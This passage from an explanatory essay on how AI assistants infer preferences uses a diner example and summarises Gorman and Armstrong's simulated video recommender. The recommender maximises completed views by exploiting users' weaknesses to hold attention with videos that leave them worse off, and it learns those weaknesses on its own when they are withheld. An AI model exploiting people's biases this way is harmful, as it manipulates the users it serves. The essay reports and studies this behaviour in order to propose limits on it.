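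The wording of the question also matters. The diner who loves steak but avoids it on principle would truthfully answer yes to "Do you like steak?" and no to "Would you like to go to a steakhouse?" An assistant that asks only about taste will therefore book the wrong restaurant. Asking "The steakhouse is fine, isn't it?" is even worse, because it encourages the diner to agree.

Each extra question also tires the diner, which makes the next one more of a burden. If the fifth question of the evening causes a loss of 3, asking about the restaurant is never worthwhile, because the better guess has an expected loss of at most 2.86. A tired diner may also start agreeing to everything, which makes the answers less informative.

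People who are asked about their preferences don't always know them. Tsaknakis and colleagues note that users seldom remember or express every relevant preference at the start. A diner who has never eaten Ethiopian food can only guess whether they would like it, and they would learn more from tasting a small dish than from answering a long questionnaire. Asking again afterwards helps, but the timing matters. For example, the thumbs-up ratings of ChatGPT's answers measured how people felt before they had acted on the advice.

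### Checking answers against behaviour

Answers and choices can each reveal errors in the other. Suppose that, when asked, 90% of people who dislike meat and 5% of people who like it would say they dislike it. If the diner who ordered one risotto says they like meat, the probability that they dislike it falls from 0.26 to 0.04, and the steakhouse becomes a good choice.

If the same diner then orders three more meatless dinners, the probability rises back to 0.54, assuming the orders are independent. But the conflict between what the diner said and what they ordered could also mean that neither explanation is right. The diner may like meat but avoid it for moral or medical reasons, or may always eat out with a vegetarian friend. Asking would be better than treating the diner as someone who may or may not dislike meat. The assistant could say, "You've said you like meat, but you usually order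 something else. Should I look for vegetarian places?"

Ratings can show when people's behaviour is a misleading guide to their preferences. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) cites a field experiment that compared people's clicks on a recommender system with their ratings. Some people clicked a lot because they couldn't find what they were looking for. A system that learned only from clicks would have treated their frustration as interest and given them more of the same.

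Behaviour can also correct what people say they want. If a diner says they want adventurous food but sends back everything except pasta, the assistant should probably book somewhere that serves pasta. But it shouldn't always trust behaviour over what people say, since a smoker may want to quit and still keep smoking.

### Exploiting the biases a system has learned

A system needs a model of cravings to interpret the smoker's behaviour correctly, but the same model would help it sell cigarettes. Gorman and Armstrong argue that it is more dangerous for an AI system to have a model of people's irrationalities than a model of their values. To influence people, a system that models only their values has to offer them something they value, whereas one that models only their irrationalities has to exploit their weaknesses.

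They illustrate this with a simulated video recommender, which picks one of 1,000 new videos for a user each day and succeeds if the user watches it to the end. Five numbers describe how much of each thing the user enjoys a video contains, such as a particular genre. Another five describe its tricks, such as cliffhangers. Each user has ten matching numbers for their tastes and their susceptibility to the tricks. The formula for success is:

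probability of watching to the end = exp(−a² − b²)

Here a is the distance between the video and the user's tastes, and b is the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses. A close match on either makes the user more likely to finish, but only the match with their tastes does them any good:

value to the user = 10 − 100 × a²

Doing something else instead of watching is worth 0. A video can therefore be worse than nothing and still hold the user's attention, as two invented examples show:

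| | a² | b² | Chance of watching to the end | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good video, few effective tricks | 0.05 | 0.60 | 52% | +5 |
| Mediocre video, effective tricks | 0.15 | 0.10 | 78% | −5 |

A recommender designed to maximize completed views will choose a mediocre video if users are more likely to finish it. In simulations with 150 users, one such recommender used information about both users' tastes and their weaknesses. Users finished about 77% of the videos it recommended, but the average value to them was about −2.4. Another recommender always picked the video that best matched the user's tastes, and users finished only about 46% of its videos, but the average value was about +3.

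Gorman and Armstrong also simulated recommenders that optimized for completed views but started with less information. One started with information about only the user's tastes and did less harm at first, but it inferred the user's weaknesses from what they watched and began to exploit them. Another, which started with information about only the weaknesses, was worse at first and improved as it learned the user's tastes. All of them moved towards the same harmful result.

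These results support a somewhat different conclusion from Gorman and Armstrong's. Withholding information about biases from a recommender designed to capture attention only delays the harm, because the recommender can learn the biases on its own. The recommender that benefited users had a different goal. The model also assumes that a system has access to a person's tastes without having to infer them from biased choices, but having to do so is what makes preference inference difficult.

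Gorman and Armstrong recommend teaching AI systems human values directly, rather than having them first learn people's biases and then infer values from behaviour. This would be safer where possible, and asking people is one way to try it. But people's answers are also biased, and Armstrong's earlier work with Mindermann showed that behaviour reveals values only if the observer makes assumptions about people's mistakes. A system that ignores biases may treat smoking as a preference and help the smoker continue.

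A more practical safeguard is to limit what a system may do with the biases it has learned. Suppose an assistant has learned that a diner prefers steak but orders whatever is quickest when hungry. It could use this to interpret their past risotto orders or to order steak in advance so that it is ready when they arrive. It could also send them an advert for an overpriced snack at six o'clock, when they are least able to resist. Participants in the study of ChatGPT inferences worried about advertisers using their vulnerabilities in this way. The restrictions they wanted on private facts would also suit learned biases. The assistant could use what it has learned about the diner's hunger to plan dinner, but couldn't share it with snack sellers.
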